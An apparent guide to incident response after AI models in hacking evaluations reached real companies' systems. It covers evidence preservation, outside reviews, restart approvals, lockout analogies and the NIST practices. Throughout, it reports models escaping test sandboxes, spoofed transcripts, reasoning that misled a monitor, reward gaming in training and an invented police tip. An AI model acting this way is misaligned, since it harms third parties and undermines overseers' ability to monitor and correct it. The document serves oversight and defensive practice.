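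A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. Suppose the partner's records manager copies the network log at 04:15 on Tuesday and sends it to the developer's records manager at 11:30. An outside investigator receives it on Wednesday at 10:00. Each entry records the file, the sender, the receiver, the reason for the transfer, and whether the hash still matches. If the hash matches on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, the file changed while the developer had it or on its way to the investigator.

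The hash cannot show whether the log was changed before 04:15. If someone removed entries at 03:00, the hash would match the incomplete version. A matching hash also does not show that the contents are true. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand account, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined in that case were spoofed. Investigators therefore have to compare transcripts with network logs, which a model should have no way to edit.

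### When preservation conflicts with other duties

Shutting down a machine erases its memory, which may hold passwords the model obtained or programs it was running. Disconnecting the machine from every network usually stops the harm and keeps the memory intact. If the shift lead can't disconnect it quickly, she should shut it down anyway, because protecting a stranger's systems matters more than a complete record. She shouldn't have to ask the records manager first.

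Rebuilding machines is less urgent than preserving evidence. The partner's incident lead should decide when engineers may wipe a machine, but only after the records manager confirms that the copies exist and their hashes match. If a customer waiting for its test results presses for a faster rebuild, a spare machine would usually solve the problem.

The October practices from NIST and its partner agencies contain a similar tension. According to National Law Review, they recommend both single-use infrastructure, which operators discard after a run, and sandbox logs that investigators can use later. Operators can do both only if they copy the logs off the machine during the run. The practices also call for automatic shutdown of affected runs, so the shutdown system should automatically save the machine's state too.

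Transcripts may contain a victim's data. In one of the Irregular incidents, the model reached several hundred rows of a company's live database, so every extra copy of those transcripts could spread the stolen data further. The victim may reasonably want everything deleted immediately. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop recognised the tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the data in them.

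The developer's general counsel should decide, after hearing from the victim. A sensible default is to keep one sealed original and use working copies without the personal data or passwords. The victim should receive its own data and a date for reviewing whether the original is still necessary. Anthropic planned to publish only one of its transcripts at first, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. That was a reasonable decision about publication, but a victim should still be able to see the record of the intrusion into its own systems.

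Developers also have secrets to protect. An unreleased model's reasoning may reveal how the developer trained it, yet the partner may need that reasoning to work out how the model found a way out of the environment. In its August post, Irregular called for organisations to share evidence such as transcripts through "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time". Its post doesn't describe the framework. At a minimum, it should say:

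- who may ask for a record, and how quickly the holder must answer;
- where people read it, and whether they may keep a copy;
- who proposes redactions, and who can overrule them.

The organisation whose secret is at stake can propose a redaction, but it shouldn't make the final decision if the passage may show its own mistake. An outside reviewer whom both sides chose before the test could read the full passage and decide. METR's practice is a partial model. After the theft of its access key, METR explained that it sorts the company data it handles into four levels of sensitivity and uses information barriers for the sensitive material.

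Evidence is hardest to preserve when the party under investigation holds the only record. A partner whose network was open usually holds the network logs, and under zero data retention it may also hold the only transcripts. Most such partners would probably behave honestly, but a victim has little reason to assume so.

Here the other organisation's incident lead should choose who makes the copy. The lead could pick one of that organisation's own engineers, watching the partner's screen, or an outside forensic firm if the system also holds other clients' material. An outside firm is the better choice if both organisations may be at fault, as in the Irregular tests.

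Keeping more than one copy of the record is better still. The partner could encrypt each transcript as the run proceeds and store a copy with the developer, which couldn't read it. A law firm could hold a second key and release it only after someone declares an incident. This would serve the purpose of zero data retention, but the contract would have to permit it.

### What the October practices say to keep

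The October practices recommend keeping the following, to the extent that an investigation needs it, according to National Law Review:

- model weights and intermediate checkpoints;
- the environments, with sandbox and network logs;
- actions and tool calls that the controls rejected;
- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it called and how it reasoned.

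It is useful to log rejected actions as well as successful commands, because the rejected actions can show that a model was trying to leave the sandbox well before it succeeded.

The practices also recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from a different model family than the one involved. In its broadest search, Anthropic used Claude to review the transcripts of Claude models. A reviewing model may accept the same faulty justifications as a model from its own family, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of the company's newer monitors. Using another company's model means showing confidential transcripts to a competitor, unless the developer can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

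A developer normally keeps the weights of a released model anyway, so preserving them takes little extra work. Early checkpoints are more likely to be deleted. The developer's storage lead should treat a checkpoint as evidence as soon as an incident involves it, even if the company has abandoned that version.

National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the practices with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. It also notes that the practices don't address privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. It suggests having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. Having lawyers in charge can protect a company's legal analysis, but privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts. The two organisations should keep the factual timeline separate from the lawyers' advice, so that they can give the victim the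 timeline without a dispute over privilege.

### Rule 37(e) and lost logs

In US federal civil cases, a party must preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a judge may do if electronic information is then lost. The rule applies when a party should have preserved the information but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery (the exchange of evidence between the parties).

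If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice. The most serious sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. These sanctions include telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, dismissing the case, or entering a default judgment.

Suppose the partner learns that a model entered a third party's database, and a week later a scheduled clean-up deletes the partner's network logs. The partner didn't intend to hide anything, so the harshest sanctions wouldn't apply. But a judge could still find that the partner should have suspended the clean-up, and could let the victim present evidence about the deleted logs. The judge would decide from the facts when the partner should have expected a lawsuit. Learning of the intrusion seems like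 enough reason to start preserving evidence, even if nobody has complained yet.

ComplexDiscovery points out that agent logs aren't automatically open to the other side in a lawsuit. Relevance and proportionality matter, as does whether a party has "possession, custody or control" of the records. If a developer's contract gives it a right to the partner's logs, a court might decide that the developer controls them, even though they are on the partner's machines. Each organisation's general counsel should decide when its legal duty to preserve evidence has begun, and either counsel can order a hold earlier.

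### How a short run record would have narrowed the search

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find its first three incidents. Judging from how that search went, it would probably have been narrower and more complete if each run had a short record attached, of the kind SC Media calls a receipt. Anthropic may already have kept some such records.

Someone or something would still have had to find the first breach by reading a transcript and noticing that a model had reached a real company. But the record of that run would have included the partner's name, the environment version and the network gateway, so Anthropic could have listed every other run with the same entries and read those first. Even the partner's name alone would have helped, because all seven affected runs came from one partner's environments. If, hypothetically, 5% of the 141,006 runs had used the faulty set-up, the list would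 have contained about 7,050 runs.

A search for runs that shared an environment with the known breach works even if the records wrongly list every run as offline, because it doesn't depend on the network entry. But a search by scenario would have found only one of the first three incidents at a time, because each took place in a different scenario.

The records wouldn't have saved much time in July, when Anthropic identified all three incidents by the second day of its review, but they would have made the review more complete. Because of the volume of material and its wish to disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI system to search for the relevant material. The search missed a whole set of transcripts, which turned up by chance in August. With a full register of runs, staff could have compared the runs that took place with the transcripts they had searched, which would have revealed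 the missing set in July.

According to SC Media, organisations without such records find that the logs have expired, that the team that ran the test isn't the one that maintains the harness, and that nobody recorded which jobs used a changed configuration. The harness should therefore write the record automatically at the start of every run and send a copy to the other organisation. The partner's records manager can be responsible for this step. At two kilobytes each, records for all 141,006 runs would need only about 282 megabytes of storage.

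### METR's review of the Anthropic incidents

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts and the ability to query the relevant models. On 9 September, it announced a signed agreement that also covered the fourth incident, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

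By early December 2026, there was no sign that METR had published its findings. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR may have needed an extension because it had four incidents and a large set of transcripts to cover.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic that readers could easily mistake for the incident review. Its 5 November report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

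METR says outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Anthropic promised access close to this. But an agreement with Anthropic can't by itself give METR access to Irregular's network logs or staff. METR could therefore explain the models' behaviour well and still be unable to establish who left the network open. A contract for a shared test should commit both organisations to cooperate with an outside investigator if either one asks for an investigation.

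An earlier case suggests that a narrower review can be quick. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, conducted the investigation. The test belonged to OpenAI alone, so the investigators didn't need a second company's cooperation to see how it had run.

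Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could veto their METR review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. For the November report, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

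METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. These are sensible minimum terms for an incident review too. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. The redactions that matter most to the victims of the Irregular tests are probably those about the network and the people who approved it. Disclosing these facts would do little to help a rival build a better model.

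## Approving resumption

Once both organisations have secured their records, someone must decide whether the test can restart. In the invented 60-hour test, the developer's head of safety decides. The ownership map gives her no time limit, so the test stays stopped until she approves a restart.

### Why few people should be able to restart a test

Many people can have the authority to stop a test, even though only one can approve a restart, because stopping by mistake usually loses only a few hours of work. Restarting by mistake can send the model back into systems that belong to someone outside the test.

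Suppose ten people could each restart a stopped test, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe test to be safe. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would restart it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

The least worried of the ten would effectively decide for everyone. The figures are invented, and colleagues who talk to each other won't judge independently. Even so, each extra person who can approve a restart alone can only make an unsafe restart more likely.

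The analyst who stopped the test shouldn't restart it either. She saw a connection to a real company's server at 02:10 and may have heard by morning that a colleague closed it, but she probably can't tell whether the repair works on all 12 test machines. She should still read the explanation of the fault before the restart, because she may notice that it doesn't account for what she saw.

### Three ways to assign the decision

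If the developer approves restarts, the decision rests with the organisation that knows the model best and can enforce a refusal by withholding access. But a stopped test may be delaying a product launch, and colleagues may press the head of safety to resume. She also can't see the partner's network, so her approval adds very little if she relies on the partner's word that the fault is gone.

A partner knows its environment and can usually tell sooner than the developer whether a repair works. However, it would be approving its own repair, often with a delivery date to meet and other customers waiting. A small firm with a few large clients may find it hard to tell one of them that the test needs another week. The partner may also know little about what the developer has found in the transcripts.

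Requiring both to approve should prevent more bad restarts. Suppose each organisation would wrongly approve 20% of unsafe restarts and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones:

| Who must approve | Unsafe restarts that go ahead | Safe restarts that someone blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 4% | 19% |

These figures are also invented and assume independent judgements. If both organisations rely on the same mistaken repair report, the 4% could rise to nearly 20%.

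Joint approval can also end in deadlock. The partner might refuse to restart until it has read the transcripts, while the developer won't share them until the partner accepts that its own network was at fault. At least the test stays off during the dispute, but the developer could lose patience and release the model without the results, or take the test to a less careful partner.

It seems better to split the decision in two. The partner's head of testing declares whether the environment is fit to run, and the developer's head of safety then decides whether to restart. Neither can overrule the other, but the head of testing can refuse only by naming a condition that the environment doesn't meet. If they disagree about whether it does, an outside reviewer they both chose before the test can settle that point. The ownership map needs a new row for the partner's declaration.

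An outsider could also approve the restart itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that outside evaluators work under contract to AI companies, and that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe. The article argues that leaving the restart to the developer is hard to defend when earlier tests have already harmed third parties.

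This is a reasonable worry, and evaluators inside a developer could help. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But an evaluator that approved a restart would have a stake in the outcome, and couldn't credibly investigate if the test went wrong again. It could instead give the head of safety a written opinion and leave the decision to her.

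### Lockout rules for dangerous machines

Factories have a similar problem when someone repairs a machine that could start unexpectedly. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates this under its lockout/tagout standard (29 CFR 1910.147).

In a typical lockout, a worker shuts the machine down, cuts off its power and puts a personal lock on the switch. She checks that the machine has no power before starting the repair. When several people work on one machine, each adds a lock, and the power stays off until the last lock is removed. One authorised employee still has primary responsibility for the group.

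As a rule, only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. If she isn't available, her employer can have it removed under a written procedure. The employer must first verify that she isn't on the site and make all reasonable efforts to contact her. The employer must also make sure she knows about the removal before she returns to work there.

Three other provisions are useful for a shared test:

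- **Outside contractors:** the site's employer and the contractor must tell each other about their lockout procedures. The site's employer must also make sure that its own staff follow the contractor's restrictions.
- **Shift changes:** the employer needs a procedure for transferring locks from the departing workers to the arriving ones, so that protection continues without a gap.
- **Trial runs:** workers may remove the locks temporarily to test the machine. They clear people and tools away, run the test, then cut the power and lock the machine again if the repair isn't finished.

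A developer and a partner could copy the personal locks in software. The partner's infrastructure lead, both records managers and the developer's incident lead would each place a hold on the test. Only the person who placed a hold, or their deputy, could lift it, and the harness would not start a run while any hold remained. The head of safety would still make the final decision, but she couldn't restart the test over the objection of someone whose work wasn't finished.

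The two organisations would exchange their hold procedures before the test. At a shift change, the arriving shift lead would place her own hold before the departing lead lifted his. A trial of the repaired network wouldn't count as a restart, and the holds would return when the trial ended.

The comparison is weakest on motivation. A worker who puts her lock on a press has a strong reason to leave it there while her hands are inside. In a hacking test, the people most at risk are strangers who have no lock and may not know the test exists. The developer's incident lead should therefore keep a hold in place for them until they have had a chance to change any passwords the model obtained. If someone never answers, the lead should record his attempts to contact that person and show that the model can no longer reach their systems before lifting the hold.

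### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a disaster that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Several people who had made important decisions that evening were dead, so he had to reconstruct part of the sequence of events from survivors' evidence and technical studies.

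The platform used a permit-to-work system. Dangerous jobs needed written permission, and someone had to sign off the permit before the equipment returned to service. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. During the day, the crew took pump A out of service for maintenance. Under a separate permit, a contractor's workers removed the pump's safety valve for testing and covered the opening with a metal plate. They hadn't put the valve back by evening, when the job stopped for the night.

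At about 21:45 pump B failed, and the night shift couldn't restart it. The operators knew that pump A was out for maintenance but that the main work hadn't started, so they began returning it to service. Cullen concluded that they didn't know about the missing valve. Condensate leaked from the covered opening and exploded at about 22:00.

He traced their ignorance to failures in the shift handover and the permit system. The permits for the pump and the valve didn't refer to each other, and staff kept suspended permits in an office away from the control room. Staff often departed from the platform's written procedure.

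A stopped AI test can have two faults at once. Suppose a logging service breaks on Monday evening, and the developer's engineer plans to repair it on Tuesday. At 02:10 the partner stops the test because of an outside connection, which it closes by 10:00. If the head of safety sees only the report on the connection, she may restart the test while the logging service is still broken, and the test won't keep records.

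All open faults and holds should therefore appear on one list, sorted by the system they affect rather than by the team that reported them. The approver and the shift lead should read it together before a restart. Cullen also recommended that permit systems include physical locks on isolation valves, which would have obstructed the night shift even if nobody had found the permit. Similarly, a test harness that cannot run while a hold is open prevents a restart even if someone overlooks the hold.

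The head of safety has to accept more uncertainty than a maintenance supervisor would. A supervisor can check whether a safety valve is in place, but nobody can establish by a similar inspection that a model won't attack a stranger again.

### What a restart decision should contain

In the invented test, the head of safety could require the following before she approves a restart:

| Condition | Who confirms it | Evidence |
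|---|---|---|
| The cause is known, or its uncertainty is stated | P: incident lead | An account of the fault, with any explanations nobody has ruled out |
| The fix works | D: security manager | Connection tests from all 12 machines |
| The monitoring works | D: duty officer | A test alarm that the partner's shift lead answered in time |
| Both sides have secured the evidence | P: records manager | Matching file hashes from both organisations |
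| Outsiders know what they need to know | D: incident lead | The time of each call, and anything the victim still needs |
| Someone has accepted the remaining risk | D: head of safety | Her signed statement |

The security manager tests the fix because the security lead approved the network before the test and missed the fault. The engineer who made the repair shouldn't test it either, since he would tend to try the connections he had just closed.

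The head of safety can sometimes approve a restart while the cause is still uncertain. In the Irregular tests, closing the network would have stopped the models from reaching real companies whether the original problem was a misunderstanding or a wrong setting. But if it was a misunderstanding, the two organisations could misunderstand each other again in the next test, so they would also need to change how they agree on the set-up.

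Her statement should be specific enough that someone could later prove it wrong. She might write, "The model may still try to leave the scope. In a test at 14:20 today, none of the 12 machines could reach the internet, and an analyst will watch every run for the first six hours." A sentence such as "I consider the risk acceptable" would record her approval but be of little use to an investigator.

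### What the October practices say about restarting

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) devotes one of its ten practices to restarting. Its title is "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", so returning to the old controls isn't enough. According to National Law Review, the practice recommends that organisations:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, harness, machine images and tool settings;
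- patch or report any vulnerabilities the agent exploited;
- confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work;
- verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- document the decision and the remaining risk they accepted, and write a report on what happened.

Under a separate practice, organisations should assess the risks before they start or resume, and go ahead only when leadership is satisfied. The Vanguard USA's version specifies senior leadership. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) interprets the guidance as calling for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting, once informed of the risks, so merely signing a form would not be enough.

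The agencies say some practices may depend on the incident's severity, which seems sensible for restarts. A chief executive doesn't need to decide whether to resume a run that paused because a monitor failed for two minutes. The two organisations could let the shift lead resume a run after a fault on an agreed list, such as a monitor outage during which the harness kept the run paused.

Verified copies matter because an ordinary backup may contain the problem. *Who Decides Which Systems Come Back First After An Attack?* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, warns that a backup made after attackers got in may carry their malicious software. Similarly, a machine image the partner saved in the 20th hour of a run may include programs the model had installed by then. The partner should rebuild from the image whose fingerprint both organisations signed before the test.

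Engineers can replay an incident in two ways. They can send the recorded commands through the new controls to see whether the controls would have blocked them, or they can let the model continue from an earlier point to see what else it might try. The second kind of replay needs many attempts because a model may respond differently each time. In one run, a model recognised a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that run, the model rarely stopped again within ten actions. Someone who had replayed it only once could have concluded either that the model would usually stop or that it would usually continue.

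Restarting training needs extra care, because a model can learn from the restart. The practices advise against recovery methods that reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026, when it saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks.

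In National Law Review's account of the practices, notifying affected parties is part of reporting rather than a condition for restarting, and no one other than the repairer has to test the fix. A developer and a partner should require both the notification and a test by someone else before restarting.

### Partial restarts and new stops

The head of safety doesn't have to restart everything at once. If the fault was in one network gateway, runs that never used it could continue while the partner repairs it. For the rest, she could approve a restart in stages:

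1. Ten runs against a fully simulated target, with no route to a real machine.
2. Fifty runs in the repaired environment, with an analyst watching each one live.
3. The remaining runs, with normal monitoring.

She should approve each stage separately, or the first approval will soon become permission for all three.

A few clean runs show very little about the model, which may not have tried to leave yet. If n independent runs all go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 50 clean runs, it could be almost 6%. In Anthropic's July search, only about one run in 23,500 was affected. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate had fallen below that figure would take about 70,000 clean runs. The early stages are therefore mainly a check on the repaired controls.

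The approval should also list what would stop the test again. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or that someone tampers with. For this test, the organisations could add four triggers:

- the model loses its assigned target;
- another client of the partner reports a fault in the same component;
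- new evidence contradicts the stated cause;
- a victim reports activity that the investigation had missed.

If the test stops twice for the same reason, someone more senior than the head of safety should decide whether to start it a third time. She presumably approved the first restart based on a mistaken explanation of the problem, and she may be reluctant to give up that explanation.

### How Anthropic stopped and restarted its tests

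Anthropic stopped "all cyber evaluations" on 23 July 2026, the day it began its review. On 31 August it reported that both internal and external tests were running again, so the external tests were paused for at most 39 days. It published no date for either restart, but the internal tests probably restarted first, because it had paused them only "briefly".

The pause also reached some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it had paused some training environments to give itself time to deploy live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August, its work was in several different states:

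| Work | Status on 31 August | What Anthropic did or still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber tests | Running | Built a live classifier, searched recent transcripts, moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation |
| External cyber tests of unreleased models | Running | Put new practices for partners in place |
| Most reinforcement learning | Running | Added a classifier to the higher-risk environments |
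| Some high-risk training environments | Paused | Review them by hand |
| Other high-risk training environments | Paused | Finish an updated classifier |

This partial restart set different conditions for different work, which is much better than restarting everything on one date. Axios reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in its own reinforcement learning. A fixed period is easy to announce, but two weeks may be too short to find a fault or longer than the repair needs. OpenAI may also have set conditions for ending its pause.

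Anthropic had used a stricter process earlier in the year. In April it froze all changes to the training environments it was using for about a month. Staff then had to recertify every repaired environment before it could return to a training run. This rule also suits test environments because it requires a decision about each one.

The scope of the July stop is less clear. UK AISI began its test of Mythos 5 on 25 July, two days after Anthropic had stopped "all" of its cyber tests. The August post describes the external pause as covering unreleased models, so UK AISI's test may have fallen outside it. Alternatively, the institute may not have needed Anthropic's permission to run the test. A partner that hears a developer has "stopped testing" can't tell whether its own test should stop. The stop notice should list the tests and models it covers, and the later approval to restart should refer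 to the same list.

### Whether Anthropic should have waited

When Anthropic resumed external tests, it had not finished its own analysis, and METR had not begun its review under a signed agreement. There is still a good case for resuming at that point. The models had reached real companies through open connections, and Anthropic could require closed connections without a full account of the models' reasoning. Without these tests, it would also have known less about what its next models could do. The Next Web criticizes how Anthropic made the decision but accepts that such testing is difficult to avoid.

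There was no sign of METR's findings by early December, so a rule requiring them first would also have kept the tests off for more than three further months. A&O Shearman argues that after a cyber-attack, waiting for complete certainty can be worse than taking a well-judged risk earlier. But that advice is for companies that are restoring their own systems and bear much of the risk themselves, while a developer that restarts a hacking test imposes some of the risk on strangers.

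The strongest reason for waiting is that Anthropic didn't yet know the extent of the problem. Its first search had missed the fourth incident in the Irregular tests, and the post announcing the restart didn't mention that incident. According to the opinion piece in TechRadar, Anthropic also said that one of its models sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days, until late September. The piece doesn't say whether the tip came from a cyber test, so the tip is weaker evidence against restarting those tests.

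The models' behaviour was also still largely unexplained. Anthropic had not fully established whether the models recognised that they were on the real internet, or whether they knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. The sandbox matters more if a model will attack real systems when it can reach them, and Anthropic described the measures it had built during the pause as "preliminary".

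Restarting closed tests seems defensible, provided that someone had verified each network. Anthropic reported that it had resumed the external tests with the new practices in place, but it didn't say how it had checked that partners were following them. The August post describes the new safeguards at some length, so The Next Web went too far in reporting that the company hadn't explained them in detail. But the post gives no evidence that the safeguards worked in the partners' environments, such as the results of a connection test or a replay. Restarting tests with internet access would have been much harder to justify, and Anthropic planned to assess those with its partners instead of allowing them by default.

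Outsiders can't check much of the decision against the conditions above. Anthropic had still not reached one of the three affected organisations on 30 July, and readers can't tell from the August post whether it had done so before the restart. The post also doesn't list the partners that had resumed, so it's unclear whether Irregular was among them. Irregular seems to have had its own hold, since Semafor's source said Irregular wouldn't restore internet access until it had a new containment process.

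None of the public accounts from Anthropic, The Next Web or Axios names a person or role that approved the restart. Anthropic wrote only that "we have resumed", and The Next Web reported that the company had made the decision. Someone at Anthropic may well be accountable for the decision and have signed a statement of the risk. If so, publishing that person's role and the conditions they set would not help an attacker, and it would show the organisations whose systems the models had entered who decided that the tests were safe to run again.
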